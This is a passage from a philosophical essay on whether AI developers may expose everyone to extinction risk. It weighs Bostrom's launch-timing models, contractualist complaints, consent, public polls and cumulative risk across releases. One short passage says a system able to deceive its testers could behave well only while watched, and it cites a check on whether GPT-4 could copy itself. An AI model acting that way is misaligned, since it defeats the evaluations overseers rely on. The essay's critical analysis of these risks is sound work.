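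Bostrom's adjustment for risk is mild. He notes that few people would toss a coin to either double their remaining life or die immediately. In his main version, the value of a life rises with its discounted, quality-adjusted length raised to the power 0.74. Someone who valued life this way would refuse the coin toss but accept a 40% chance of immediate death to double the amount of good life ahead. Most people would surely refuse that too. Bostrom took the figure of 0.74 from studies in health economics, and it is hard to be confident that it holds for gambles like this one.

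His later models separate the time before artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he leaves loosely defined, from a pause between building it and releasing it widely. He expects safety research to progress fastest just after AGI exists, because researchers can then study the real system. His motto is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should build AGI quickly and then possibly pause before releasing it widely. In one scenario, the risk falls at a yearly rate of 70% for about four months, 25% for the next year, and much more slowly after that. If AGI existed today and carried a 20% risk, the best pause would be 1.3 years. If AGI were five years away and developers could speed up their work, they should launch 3.7 years earlier than they otherwise would.

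The advice to hurry depends on these rates of progress, which Bostrom assumes rather than measures. He also estimates that the leading developer is a few months ahead, so a company that paused for 1.3 years would probably lose its lead.

In another model, developers do not know how dangerous the system is and learn from tests as they go. Testing can lower or raise the average risk at launch. In one scenario, it lengthens the average delay from 3.9 years to about 5 and cuts the average risk from 22.9% to 20.6%. In a second, it shortens the delay from 6.3 years to 4.2 and raises the risk from 15.4% to 16.9%, because good results justify launching sooner. The model resembles Frick's decomposition test in that what developers may do at each stage depends on what they know by then. Bostrom adds that testing is valuable only if decision-makers are willing and able to act on the results.

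### The young and the old

Bostrom does not compare individual complaints. The comparison that follows is not his, but it applies Frick's rule to figures like his.

Suppose success adds 20 years to everyone's life and launching carries a 40% risk of killing everyone. One person has 60 years left and another has 8.

| | Person with 60 years left | Person with 8 years left |
|---|---|---|
| Expected years if nobody launches | 60 | 8 |
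| Expected years after a launch | 0.6 × 80 = 48 | 0.6 × 28 = 16.8 |
| Expected change | −12 | +8.8 |
| Complaint against launching | 0.4 × 60 = 24 | 0.4 × 8 = 3.2 |
| Complaint against never launching | 0.6 × 20 = 12 | 0.6 × 20 = 12 |

The ex ante Pareto principle does not apply, because the launch is a bad bet for one person and a good bet for the other. Under Frick's rule, the strongest complaint against launching is 24 and the strongest against never launching is 12, so the developer should not launch.

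In this example everyone would gain the same 20 years, so the person with the most to lose, who breaks even at a 25% risk, effectively sets the limit. If those affected include a newborn with 80 years ahead of her, the limit falls to 20%, where she breaks even. Bostrom's average person would accept up to 33%. At a 30% risk, launching would increase humanity's total expected years of life, but the developer could not justify it to the newborn, however many old people wanted to go ahead.

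With a prize of 1,400 years, everyone has better prospects if the developer launches today than if nobody ever launches. At a 40% risk, both people can expect 840 more years of life with a launch, compared with 60 or 8 without one. Even the newborn gains unless the risk is above 94%.

That unanimity no longer holds if each year counts 3% less than the one before. The person with 60 years left then has the equivalent of 21.4 years without a launch and 19.5 with one, so she is again better off without it. Frick's rule would still favour launching, because the older person's complaint against never launching is the strongest.

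Even without discounting, people who all want to launch can disagree about when. Suppose again that the risk starts at 40% and falls by a tenth each year. By Bostrom's formula, the person with 8 years left should want to launch immediately, because she would probably die while waiting. The person with 60 years left should want to wait 10.6 years, until the risk is about 13%. Waiting that long would cut the older person's life expectancy from 840 years to 329, while launching now would give the younger person 840 years instead of 1,029.

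A contractualist could choose the date that minimises the largest loss anyone bears, measuring each person's loss against the date she would prefer. For these two people, that date is about two years away, and each loses around 108 expected years. If a patient with six months to live joins them, the date moves to about seven weeks from now. The rule gives most power to the youngest person when the prize is small, and to the person closest to death when it is huge. It is hard to believe that one dying patient should be able to hurry eight billion people into a risk of nearly 40%. Contractualists who refuse to let headaches outweigh Ann's life may have to accept this, or explain why losing a chance of 1,400 extra years is less bad than the arithmetic implies.

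Bostrom's formula probably understates this conflict, because it assumes each person's chance of dying stays the same from year to year. Under the formula, someone expected to live 60 more years has about a 15% chance of dying in the next ten. But by Bostrom's own figures, a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country has a yearly death rate of at most 0.08%. Her chance of dying during a ten-year wait is therefore under 1%, while the risk from AI would fall from 40% to 14%.

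### Who is worse off

Bostrom recognises that the best launch date differs between people. Those who are old, sick, poor or miserable should generally prefer an earlier launch, because they have less to lose and may not live to see a later one. He argues that giving priority to the worse off therefore strengthens the case for speed. Poor people also tend to have fewer years left. The gap in life expectancy at birth between the richest and poorest countries can exceed 25 years. Poor countries have younger populations, which narrows the gap in average remaining years but doesn't close it.

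Old people have fewer years left but have already lived more, so whether they count as worse off depends on how one measures a life. Bostrom rejects the idea that having lived longer weakens a person's claim. He imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old who will both die at 30, and a single dose of medicine that would let one of them live to 50. He thinks the 10-year-old's claim to it is no stronger. He finds it more plausible to compare total lifespans. By that measure, the worst off in rich countries are people aged about 80, because they missed the medical progress that the young can expect and have not yet outlived the average by much.

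These comparisons rank people by how they would fare without superintelligence. But a catastrophe would change the ranking, since a 20-year-old who died in it would have had only 20 years of life. If the value of a life rises with the square root of its total length, then in the earlier gamble, with 20 years to gain and a 40% risk, a 20-year-old's expected loss is about 2.7 times an 80-year-old's expected gain. If all years count equally, it is about 1.4 times. Priority for the worse off can therefore favour caution if it applies to how people end up as well as to where they start.

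Bostrom also considers what he calls the "full cup" view, that years beyond about 70 add little to a person's life. On this view, the old have little to gain or lose and the young have a great deal to lose, so the best launch date would be significantly later. Bostrom rejects this view. He thinks people undervalue extreme old age only because they associate it with illness and loneliness. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

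That is good evidence that old people value their lives, but it weakens another assumption, used in most of Bostrom's tables, that life after superintelligence would be twice as good. Someone who would give up no more than one month in twelve for excellent health thinks a healthy year is at most about 9% better than one of her own. Most of the extra value would have to come from something other than better health, such as wealth or company.

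### Doubts about the prize

Bostrom calls 1,400 years conservative because a superintelligence might also prevent accidents and infectious diseases. But the figure assumes that every survivor gets the treatment and that the death rate falls as soon as the launch succeeds. Elsewhere, he doubts that systems just short of AGI would reduce deaths quickly, since new medicines need clinical trials and time to reach the whole world. A superintelligence might shorten those delays, but it would still need time to treat eight billion people. If this took 10 years, the person with 8 years left would have about a 29% chance of living to benefit.

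A contractualist also needs to know who would get the treatment. Bostrom notes that citizens of the leading country and those involved in a successful launch might gain more than others, but he leaves the question outside the paper's scope. Someone who could not get the treatment would be like Jeb under the flight path, facing a risk of death with little to gain, even if the average survivor lived for 1,400 years.

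The calculation also leaves out any life worse than death, because both quality figures have to be positive. Bostrom suggests that people could tolerate an even higher chance of *misaligned* superintelligence, meaning one with the wrong aims, because it might not kill everybody. He thinks that, on his assumptions, the tolerable chance could plausibly be as high as 100%. This is one of the weakest steps in the paper, because people who survived under a hostile superintelligence might have no control over their lives, and nothing in the model shows that they would be glad to be alive.

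A large enough prize can also justify a large risk even when the prize is unlikely. Suppose survival has a 1% chance of bringing 1,400 years and a 99% chance of bringing the usual 40. The average survivor can then expect 53.6 years, and the threshold is still 25%. In the online discussion of Bostrom's paper, one critic objected that the same reasoning would have justified earlier generations in gambling everything on slim chances of immortality. They might well have wiped themselves out, and nobody alive today would exist. The 1% example suggests the objection is a good one.

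### Comparing with "never"

Comparing an immediate launch only with never launching makes it look easier to justify than it is. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, launching now gives the average person 700 expected years, compared with 40 if there is never a launch. Waiting 9.4 years would give her about 910. She can therefore object to an immediate launch even though it is much better for her than no launch.

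Medicine might also defeat ageing without superintelligence. Bostrom examines a case in which the ordinary death rate drops to 1 in 1,400 a year as soon as AGI becomes available. With a starting risk of 50%, the best pause in one scenario rises from 1.3 years to 6.3, or to 14.9 if people discount the future by 1.5% a year instead of 3%. He adds that merely foreseeing such a breakthrough would be a reason to wait, and he has agreed that progress in longevity medicine would be a good way to make a later launch better for people alive today. But he doesn't estimate how likely the breakthrough is, so readers can't tell how much weight these longer delays deserve.

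Waiting has its own dangers. A ban could drive the work into secret or military projects, and computing power might build up in the meantime and make later progress more sudden. Bostrom also worries that a temporary pause could become permanent. If the people in charge are always fairly young and healthy, each new group may have its own reasons to wait another few decades. These are sensible reasons not to assume that a well-run delay is available, but they do not show that an immediate launch is justifiable to people who would be safer with a delay, especially if developers fail to delay because each expects the others to carry on.

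### Children, parents and the end of the world

People care about more than how long they themselves live. An old woman might prefer a later launch for her grandchildren's sake. Bostrom replies that young people also love their parents and grandparents, who would benefit from an earlier launch, so the effects may roughly cancel out. This is a fair point about people who are already alive, but it doesn't apply to the wish to have descendants or the hope that humanity will outlast one's own death. Extinction would defeat both, but they could still come true if nobody launched.

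A simple extension of the model shows how much this matters. Suppose a person values humanity's survival as much as K extra years of her own life, and that humanity would survive if nobody launched. She gains from a launch if

x < 1,360 / (1,400 + K).

If K is 40 years, so that she cares about humanity's survival as much as about the rest of her own life, the threshold falls only from 97% to 94%. K would have to be 1,320 years to lower it to 50%. But if each year counts 3% less than the one before, caring equally about humanity's survival and the rest of her life lowers the threshold from 44% to 28%. With a 20-year prize and no discounting, caring equally about them lowers it from 33% to 20%.

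Concern for future people has a bigger effect on the date. Suppose, as one reader of the paper did, that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, the average person would then accept a delay of nearly 20 years instead of 9.4. For this modest sacrifice, the risk of extinction at launch would fall from about 19% to 6%. Contractualists can take concern for future people into account because those who have it are alive today.

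It is unclear how much people care about future generations. Häggström, who does care about them, thinks most people would reject even a 1% risk of an AI catastrophe in exchange for living to 1,000, but he offers no survey to support this. A commenter on Bostrom's paper took the opposite view, noting that people are having fewer children and that participants in a study by Schubert and colleagues did not find extinction uniquely bad when asked in the simplest way. But someone can think extinction is no worse than other terrible disasters and still refuse to risk it for a longer life.

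Jan Kulveit, another commenter, objected that the model leaves out much of what ordinary people want, including happy lives for their children, a world that doesn't end and the ability to understand the world they live in. Bostrom answered that AI could help people understand the world, and that the wish to avoid extinction belongs in a separate analysis of how to minimise that risk. He has put off that analysis and may never write it. His second answer is unsatisfying because a living person's wish that the world not end is one of her own interests, so even a calculation restricted to existing people should include it.

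Kulveit also predicted that people would cite the paper as support for speeding up AI and forget its restrictions, which Bostrom admitted was plausible. Häggström is harsher, and calls the restriction to existing people "a kind of deniability clause" that lets Bostrom disown reckless conclusions as mere results of a calculation. Bostrom's defence is that philosophers often work out what follows from one view at a time, and that several of his earlier papers did the same from a perspective that includes all possible future people. That is a good defence of writing the paper, but it would not help a developer who relied on the result. The developer would have to defend the assumptions as well as the arithmetic, and would still have to answer Häggström's complaint that nobody asked for people's consent.

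## Whether a favourable calculation makes asking people unnecessary

Suppose a developer could defend every assumption in such a calculation, so that launching its system would improve the prospects of everyone alive. Would it still have to ask them? In a variation on Häggström's taxi story, everyone in the car has swallowed a deadly poison and the only hospital is across the canal, so jumping the gap is now the best bet for all of them. If the driver jumps without a word, he has chosen well, but his passengers could still complain that he should have asked, because they were right behind him and could have answered in seconds.

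A developer cannot ask eight billion people for their consent. In his 2025 paper, Häggström starts from the thought that it would be immoral of Altman to risk Häggström's life without his informed consent, but he does not demand a veto. Like Hansson, he thinks giving everyone a veto would block large projects in general, including the kind of technological progress that has made societies rich. He asks instead for "democratically legitimate collective consent", which would require elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. He writes that none of this exists at present. One of his reasons for seeking consent applies even if the companies succeed and avoid extinction. He expects AI to upend the labour market and transform every part of society, and he thinks doing that to people without their clear agreement looks like an injustice.

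In his 2026 reply to Bostrom, Häggström goes further and asks for agreement from a solid majority of the world's population. An American election could not provide that, because the United States has only about 4% of the world's people, though it might seem to meet his earlier demand, at least for American companies. Häggström complains that Bostrom does not mention consent. He also considers the defence that people are confused about what they want and that their true preferences are closer to Bostrom's calculation, which he calls paternalism. He does not reject all paternalism, only the kind that offers people very long lives at a 95% risk that everyone dies. That kind is easier to reject than one with a 1% risk, so the case for asking people needs an argument that still works when the odds are good.

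### Surgery on everyone at once

Bostrom argues by comparison with risky surgery that a large risk can be worth taking. But in surgery, a favourable calculation entitles the surgeon only to recommend the operation. A competent patient may refuse it even if it is plainly in her interest.

A developer can reply that a surgical patient decides only for herself. If she refuses, the patient in the next bed can still have the operation. A closer analogy is a ward of 100 patients with the same slowly fatal disease. The only treatment is a gas that the hospital must release through the ventilation, and it will either cure all of them or kill all of them. No one can leave the ward. Sixty patients want the gas and forty refuse it.

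Releasing the gas would endanger forty people against their will, while withholding it would deny sixty people what they regard as their best chance. Each group wants control over its own survival, and neither can have it without deciding for the other, so the ordinary right to refuse treatment does not settle the matter. The two groups still differ, because releasing the gas does something to the forty, whereas withholding it leaves the sixty with a disease that nobody gave them. Many people would think this difference matters, but it is less clear that it should decide the question, especially if only one person were unwilling instead of forty.

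Whatever one concludes about the ward case, it does not justify a doctor releasing the gas without speaking to anyone, let alone a company that sells the gas making the decision on its own. The patients are awake, so they can be asked. Someone who thinks that no patient should have a veto can still expect the hospital to tell the patients what it is considering, ask what they want and take their answers seriously.

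The analogy with urgent surgery also fits some people better than others. It is close for someone with a week to live, but a healthy 20-year-old is more like a person considering an operation now to prevent a disease she expects in sixty years. A good surgeon would tell her to wait if the technique were improving every year.

### Justification in place of consent

One could argue that a good enough justification makes consent unnecessary. In Scanlon's example, officials dig up hazardous waste without the residents' permission. If consent serves only to protect people, then asking them after a careful calculation seems only to add delay.

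Some historical precedent supports this view. Nobody voted on agriculture or the industrial revolution, though both transformed almost everyone's life and harmed many people on the way. It is hard to say what would have counted as society's consent to them. But those changes came from millions of small decisions over generations, and no one was in a position to ask. Advanced AI is different because a few companies make the main decisions, and they know what they are risking.

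Häggström describes a closer precedent. Before the first nuclear test, in July 1945, physicists on the Manhattan Project worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Three of them concluded that this was very unlikely, but ended their report by recommending further work. The test went ahead. Häggström finds a similar passage in OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4. The report concluded that the model probably could not yet copy itself and gather resources, and called for more research. OpenAI then released the model.

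Scientists now know that the first nuclear test could not have set the atmosphere on fire. If justification replaces consent, whether the physicists wronged anybody by not asking depends only on whether their evidence was good enough. Many people will feel uneasy about that, though they might be doubting the calculation rather than objecting to the lack of permission. The physicists also had wartime secrecy as an excuse, which a company preparing a product launch does not have.

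The greater difficulty is that the developer currently does the calculation. Häggström argues that no finite set of tests can cover all the situations a system will meet after release. A system capable of deceiving its testers could also behave well only while they were watching. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found no stated limit on acceptable risk in one developer's safety policy, and no evidence that the developer had consulted the public or sought guidance from regulators about where to set one. How to define acceptable risk for advanced AI in a way that relates to actual harms is an unsolved problem, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), which includes affected members of the public among those who should work on it.

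Other industries also impose risks without asking each person's permission, but a public body usually judges whether those risks are justified. The Centre for Future Generations' *Establishing AI risk thresholds* found that in nuclear energy, aviation, food and pharmaceuticals, government agencies commonly define how much risk is acceptable by weighing a technology's benefits against its dangers. So although justification seems to replace consent in these industries, they do not support letting a company judge its own justification.

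Even an honest and accurate calculation would protect people without respecting their authority over their own lives or giving them a share of responsibility for the result. Anyone who thinks a favourable calculation makes asking people unnecessary has to argue either that authority and responsibility matter little when eight billion people share a risk, or that a good enough outcome outweighs them.

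### Consent as well as justification

In medicine, a surgeon needs both the patient's agreement and a good reason to operate. He may not perform a useless and dangerous operation even if a desperate patient begs for it. By the same standard, an AI developer would have to show that the risk is a good bet for each person and also obtain the public's agreement. Häggström similarly thinks developers must show before release that the risk is small, and he also asks for collective consent.

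A worldwide vote would have the weakness Hansson found in majority decisions, which is that those who lose the vote have not consented. If 60% of the world's people agreed, 3.2 billion would not have. About a quarter of the world's people are under 15, and they have the most years to lose. Perhaps parents could vote on a child's behalf, as they decide about a child's surgery, but no country's elections allow this.

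A majority's approval is therefore better understood as authorisation than as consent, but it serves some of the same purposes. A developer that had to persuade several billion people would need to explain its safety measures and offer them a share of the benefits, which protects even those who voted no. A vote also gives everyone's judgement equal weight. Requiring unanimous agreement would bring back the veto that Häggström rejects.

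Another objection is that asking takes time, and people die while they wait. On Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day, a year's delay means about 62 million deaths, or 0.8% of everyone alive. If superintelligence could have saved those people, then those who insist on a vote are also imposing harm on others without asking for their consent.

This is a serious objection, but the figure of 62 million is an upper limit, because it assumes that the launch would have succeeded and ended all death at once. Even on that assumption, if researchers used a year's delay to cut the risk of extinction from 10% to 9%, they would save on average 80 million of the eight billion people now alive, more than the 62 million who would die during that year. In many of Bostrom's own scenarios, developers should wait for years while safety improves, and they could use that time to ask people for their consent.

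Asking for consent is hardest to justify when the risk would not fall during the wait, because people then die from the delay and no one is made safer. Medical research suggests that it may still be right to ask. Researchers could probably find cures sooner if they could experiment on people without permission, and some patients die because they cannot. Yet almost nobody concludes that researchers should conscript their subjects. Admittedly, conscription would single out a few victims for the benefit of others, while a shared AI risk falls on everyone, including those who hope to gain from it. But the example shows that people accept consent requirements that lead to deaths, including the deaths of patients who would gladly have waived those requirements.

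### A principle people could reject

So far, consent has been either superfluous or an extra condition that contractualism does not supply. It could also enter through the test itself. Contractualists assess general principles, and the developer is relying on one:

*A private firm may expose everyone to a risk of death whenever, by its own estimate, doing so improves each person's prospects.*

An alternative principle would also require the people at risk to have an effective say in the decision. The question is whether anyone could reasonably reject the developer's principle in favour of this one, even if the estimate is correct in this case.

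Scanlon's account of the value of choice gives some grounds for asking people even when the calculation is favourable. In *What We Owe to Each Other*, he distinguishes several reasons for wanting what happens to depend on one's own choice. A person who orders from a menu is more likely to get something she enjoys than if the waiter chooses for her. A present for her husband means more if she picked it herself, even if an expert would have picked better. And if her parents arrange her marriage while other adults choose their own spouses, the arrangement marks her as not competent to run her own life.

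The diner's reason is strong when people differ in how cautious they are, as the parents choosing between vaccines did. It is weaker for a global vote, because one voter among billions has almost no chance of changing the outcome, so she cannot choose what she gets as a diner can from a menu. She is protected instead by the developer's need to satisfy a great many people like her. The other two reasons apply better to a global vote. Whether humanity should gamble its existence on a longer and stranger life is as personal as a collective question can be, and people have reason to want the answer to reflect what they care about. If a few hundred employees settle it among themselves, they treat everyone else as people whose opinions do not matter.

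Residents near the hazardous waste could protect themselves by staying indoors, but the only choice that could protect anyone from an AI catastrophe is the collective one about whether to take the risk. People therefore have more reason to insist on having that choice.

A related objection concerns power. Some political philosophers define freedom as not being at another person's mercy. On their view, a slave whose kind master never interferes with him is still unfree, because the master could interfere whenever he liked. In 2022, the philosophers Kritika Maheshwari and Sven Nyholm applied this idea to risk, arguing that imposing a risk on others can be wrong because it dominates them. A favourable calculation does not answer this objection, because a master who correctly calculates what is best for his slave still has power over him.

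Truthdig makes the same complaint more crudely, calling the companies' conduct tyranny. It also recalls that Altman told The New Yorker in 2016 that OpenAI was planning to let large parts of the world elect representatives to a governance board. His reason was that if he were an outsider, he would want to know why these people got to decide what happened to him. OpenAI never set up the board. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading labs of "gambling with our lives" in a post that Axios reports drew over 110 million views.

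Companies that promise to limit what they do can later withdraw the promise. The campaign website *Do not accept*, which presents the dangers of AI as terms of service that nobody agreed to, gives an example. In 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. It dropped this commitment in 2026, arguing that pausing made no sense if rivals kept racing. The decision may have been sensible, but people who had relied on the promise had no part in it, which is what the domination objection is about.

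A developer might answer that the law limits its power. The European Union and California already regulate advanced AI, as Noetel points out in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (2026). This is the right kind of answer. Drivers also endanger pedestrians without their consent, but pedestrians help choose the legislators who set the speed limit, and a driver who ignores it can lose his licence. Many people put at risk by AI have no such control over the developer. A Kenyan, for example, has no influence over the law of California. The comparison with driving also shows that domination is an argument for public control rather than for a personal veto.

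A more practical reason to reject the developer's principle is that it would apply to every firm, including those that calculate badly. Suppose ten firms each have an independent 10% chance of wrongly concluding that their system is a good bet for everyone. The chance that at least one makes this mistake is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Under the principle, that firm may go ahead even if the other nine have looked at the same kind of system and decided against it. People at risk can therefore object to the principle without claiming that any particular firm is careless.

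Someone who will die before the public decides has the strongest complaint against waiting. If a launch has a 90% chance of giving her 1,400 more years, she loses 1,260 expected years by waiting, and a contractualist who counts only years of life must side with her and accept the developer's principle.

One reply is to doubt the promised benefit, and there are good reasons to. The other is that her need, however great, does not entitle her to a rescue that endangers everyone else's life without their agreement. This seems right to many people in ordinary cases. A patient dying of kidney failure may stand to gain more from a healthy stranger's kidney than he would lose by giving it up, but that does not entitle her to have it taken from him. The developer will object that the stranger gets nothing in return, whereas everyone could gain from superintelligence. But even if the trade were good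 for the stranger, most people would probably say that he may refuse it.

On this third position, people may be entitled to less than consent. They can insist on whatever say a principle would have to give them before nobody could reasonably reject it, and for some risks a trustworthy regulator might be enough. The requirement can also lapse. If an asteroid were due to destroy the Earth next week and one government could deflect it with a missile that carried a 1% risk of disaster, that government should fire the missile without waiting for a referendum. A strict demand for consent as well as justification would forbid this, which counts against that demand. AI developers, by contrast, have had years to ask people, and they are creating the danger themselves.

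### Thirty-five releases

If people ought to have a say, someone has to decide what risk to ask them about. In 2023, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed the term "Faust parameter" for the highest probability of extinction that a person would accept in exchange for continued AI development, and gave his own as 2%. By Häggström's account, Aaronson reasons that so many other things threaten humanity that the hope of AI saving us from them is worth a 2% risk. Häggström says only that his own figure is well below the present risk, which he puts in double-digit percentages.

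He does warn against applying such a figure to one release at a time. If 2% is acceptable for one OpenAI model, it would seem acceptable for the next, and for each new model from Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. If the risks are independent, the chance of surviving n releases at 2% each is 0.98ⁿ.

| Number of releases | Chance of survival at 2% each | Chance of survival at 0.5% each |
|---|---|---|
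| 1 | 98% | 99.5% |
| 10 | 82% | 95% |
| 35 | 49% | 84% |
| 100 | 13% | 61% |

If each release carries a 2% risk, the chance of surviving them all falls below half at the 35th. To keep the total risk of 35 releases at 2%, each could carry only about 0.06%. Aaronson's figure was for AI development as a whole, so a company that applied it to each of its products would expose everyone to many times the risk they would tolerate.

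The risks may not be independent. The outcome of every release might depend on a single unknown fact, such as whether present training methods can produce hostile goals at all, in which case the total risk could be little more than 2%. Each safe release would also be some evidence that the next will be safe. But later systems are more capable than earlier ones, so a good record with weak systems gives limited reassurance about stronger ones.

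Unlike the 20 companies whose products did much the same thing, these developers may offer people a new benefit with every release. Suppose each release raises everyone's well-being by 3%. One release then multiplies expected well-being by 0.98 × 1.03, or about 1.009, and 35 releases multiply it by 1.39. By expected value, both the single release and the whole series are good bets, but the series gives people a 51% chance that everyone dies and a 49% chance of lives nearly three times as good.

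Most people would surely turn that down, including many who would have agreed to each release in turn. Agreeing to each release does not amount to agreeing to the whole series. Developers who want the public's approval therefore need to ask about the total risk from all companies over some period. This is difficult when safety assessments look only at a system's *marginal* risk, the danger it adds to what is already available. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, how to measure risk in a way that reflects its build-up across the whole industry is an unsolved problem.

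### What people say they would accept

Some surveys have asked the public about trade-offs of this kind. The most useful one questioned 933 Australians in 2025. According to Noetel, half of them would not accept even a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and extending lifespans by 20 years.

Half the respondents turned down the bet at a 1% risk, even though accepting it would raise their life expectancy. Someone with 40 years left who accepts can expect 0.99 × 60, or 59.4 years, and by the earlier formula the extra 20 years would be worth any risk below 33%. Those who refused may care about humanity's survival as well as their own, be much more cautious than the formula assumes, or not believe they would get the extra years. Only 23% of the sample trusted technology companies to ensure that AI is safe. Whatever the explanation, a developer cannot claim that people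 would say yes if asked. Häggström was also somewhat too confident in expecting the average person to dismiss such an offer as absurd, since it seems that up to half might consider it.

The wording of the questions clearly affects the answers. In the same survey, 94% expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation, where the risk of death is about one in 30 million per flight. Many of them must also be among those who did not rule out a 1% risk. Their answers presumably differ because only one question mentioned large benefits.

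Noetel reports that 80% of respondents would support delaying advanced AI by 10 years to reduce the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%, and that most would support even a 50-year delay. If "catastrophe" means that everyone dies, the 10-year delay would save, on average, 360 million of the people now alive. But at 170,000 deaths a day, about 620 million people would die during those 10 years. Someone who believed that AI would otherwise save them all should oppose the delay. Noetel does not mention these deaths or define "catastrophe" when summarising the question, so it is hard to know whether respondents had weighed the deaths or had not thought of them.

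The firm Public First asked Americans about a different trade-off in an online poll for Politico on 13–15 September 2026, days after Coxon's resignation. Sputnik's *民调：大多数美国人认为人工智能毁灭人类的风险真实存在* (2026) reports that 43% would accept the United States falling behind other countries in AI if that made the systems safer, while 37% would take the risk to keep its lead. On pausing the development of more advanced systems, 48% were in favour and 31% wanted to continue because of the benefits. Sputnik is a Russian state agency and so not an ideal source on American opinion, but its figure of 63% who see at least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity fits the "about two-thirds" in The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). Neither trade-off had more than half the respondents on one side, so a vote on these questions might not produce a solid majority.

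Other polls from the same month had similar results. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found 73% concerned about a potential threat to human survival and 86% in favour of independent safety standards for AI companies. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. People with these concerns might accept a small risk or no risk at all.

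### The condition of public buy-in

The best-known demand for the public's agreement is a short statement that the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, published on 22 October 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). It calls for a ban on building superintelligence until most scientists agree that developers will do so safely and keep it under control, and until the project has "strong public buy-in" (Hardin, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, 2026). The signatories included five Nobel laureates and public figures from both the American left and right, and there were over 50,000 by the time of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65*.

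The statement thus requires consent as well as justification. The ban would stay in place unless scientists agreed that superintelligence was safe and the public supported building it. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed the statement, describes the proposal as simply a requirement for adequate safety measures, which covers the scientists' agreement but leaves out the public's support.

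The institute released a survey at the same time. For *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), the polling firm Bryson Gillette questioned 2,000 American adults online between 29 September and 5 October 2025. Respondents first read a description that defined "superhuman AI" as systems that far exceed the best human performance at virtually all mental tasks, and said that supporters expect enormous benefits while critics warn of extreme risks. According to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*, 30% thought that nobody should ever develop it, and another 34% thought that developers should do so only after confirming that they can control it and make it safe.

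These people had not overlooked the benefits. In the whole sample, 58% thought that ending disease, ageing and death was a good reason to develop superhuman AI, and 66% thought that possible extinction was a good reason not to. Opposition did not come mainly from ignorance either. Of those who scored highest on a test of what AI can already do, 79% counted extinction as a good reason against development, compared with 48% of those who scored lowest. However, about half of the respondents who worked in AI supported unrestricted development. Since "safe" can mean anything from no risk to a small one, these answers don't show what probability of catastrophe the respondents would accept.

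The Future of Life Institute's leaders claimed more than its survey supports. Its president, Max Tegmark, said that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. The institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 5% supported the status quo of fast, unregulated development. But Bryson Gillette classed 16% of adults as willing to let superhuman AI go ahead through normal business processes or as quickly as possible, and another 16% as ambiguous. Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder, said that the institute had asked humanity whether this was acceptable and that nobody building these systems had, but the survey covered only 2,000 Americans.

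The statement does not define "strong public buy-in". A company could take it to mean a good poll result, which an effective advertising campaign might produce. A stricter reader could ask for a referendum in every country. The survey suggests something in between. When Bryson Gillette asked who should determine whether and how to develop superhuman AI, the most popular answers were international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations, with the companies fourth. Many people apparently want somebody independent to decide for them, rather than to decide themselves.

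Elections of the kind Häggström wants also need voters who care about the issue. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) presents a poll of 3,008 registered American voters taken from 29 May to 3 June 2026. It found that 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. The alarm in September 2026 may have changed this, and Senator Bernie Sanders has since proposed a ban on superintelligence. But a voter who ranks AI below the cost of living will choose her representative for other reasons, so the winner cannot claim that this voter approved the risk. Pollsters ask about the risk directly, but respondents answer after reading a paragraph or two, far less than a surgeon would have to explain before an operation.

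## Whether a panel can apply the test for everyone else

A deliberating panel gives people time to think, unlike a poll. Suppose 100 people drawn by lot spend several weekends considering whether to release an AI system that is expected to bring large benefits but has a 1% chance of killing everyone, and 65 vote to release it.

The developer could present the vote as evidence that nobody has a strong enough complaint against the release, as a forecast that about 65% of the public would approve if they knew as much as the panel, or as consent given on behalf of everyone else. A panel that is good for one of these purposes may be useless for another.

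### Evidence, forecast or consent

A contractualist wants to know whether anyone could reasonably reject the release. Panel members can help because they know things about their own lives that an expert may overlook. A single member's objection might show that the release is unjustifiable, even if the other 99 vote for it. But 100 votes in favour would show only that none of those people had, or thought of, a good enough objection. The record of the discussion therefore gives the developer better evidence about complaints than the vote does.

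The political scientist James Fishkin developed Deliberative Polls, in which a random sample of people answer questions before and after they discuss an issue. Lafont (2017), in *Can Democracy be Deliberative & Participatory?*, explains the reasoning behind them. The sample's first answers show what the public thinks now, so its later answers plausibly show what the public would think if everyone had the same information and discussion.

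A panel of 100 gives only a rough forecast. If its members were a random sample and decided independently, the share of the public who would accept would probably be between 56% and 74%. People who deliberate together influence one another, so the real margin is wider, and several separate panels would be a better test. Even a perfect forecast would be only a form of hypothetical consent, and it would also predict that 35% of people would refuse.

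Such a forecast is hard to check. In a symposium introduced by Mansbridge, the political scientist Christopher Achen points out that voters have usually rejected proposals from citizens' assemblies when the referendums were well publicised. Irish voters did accept proposals on abortion and same-sex marriage, but he says polls already showed majorities for both. A defender can reply that the voters who rejected the other proposals had not deliberated. That may be true, but then an ordinary referendum can never prove the forecast wrong.

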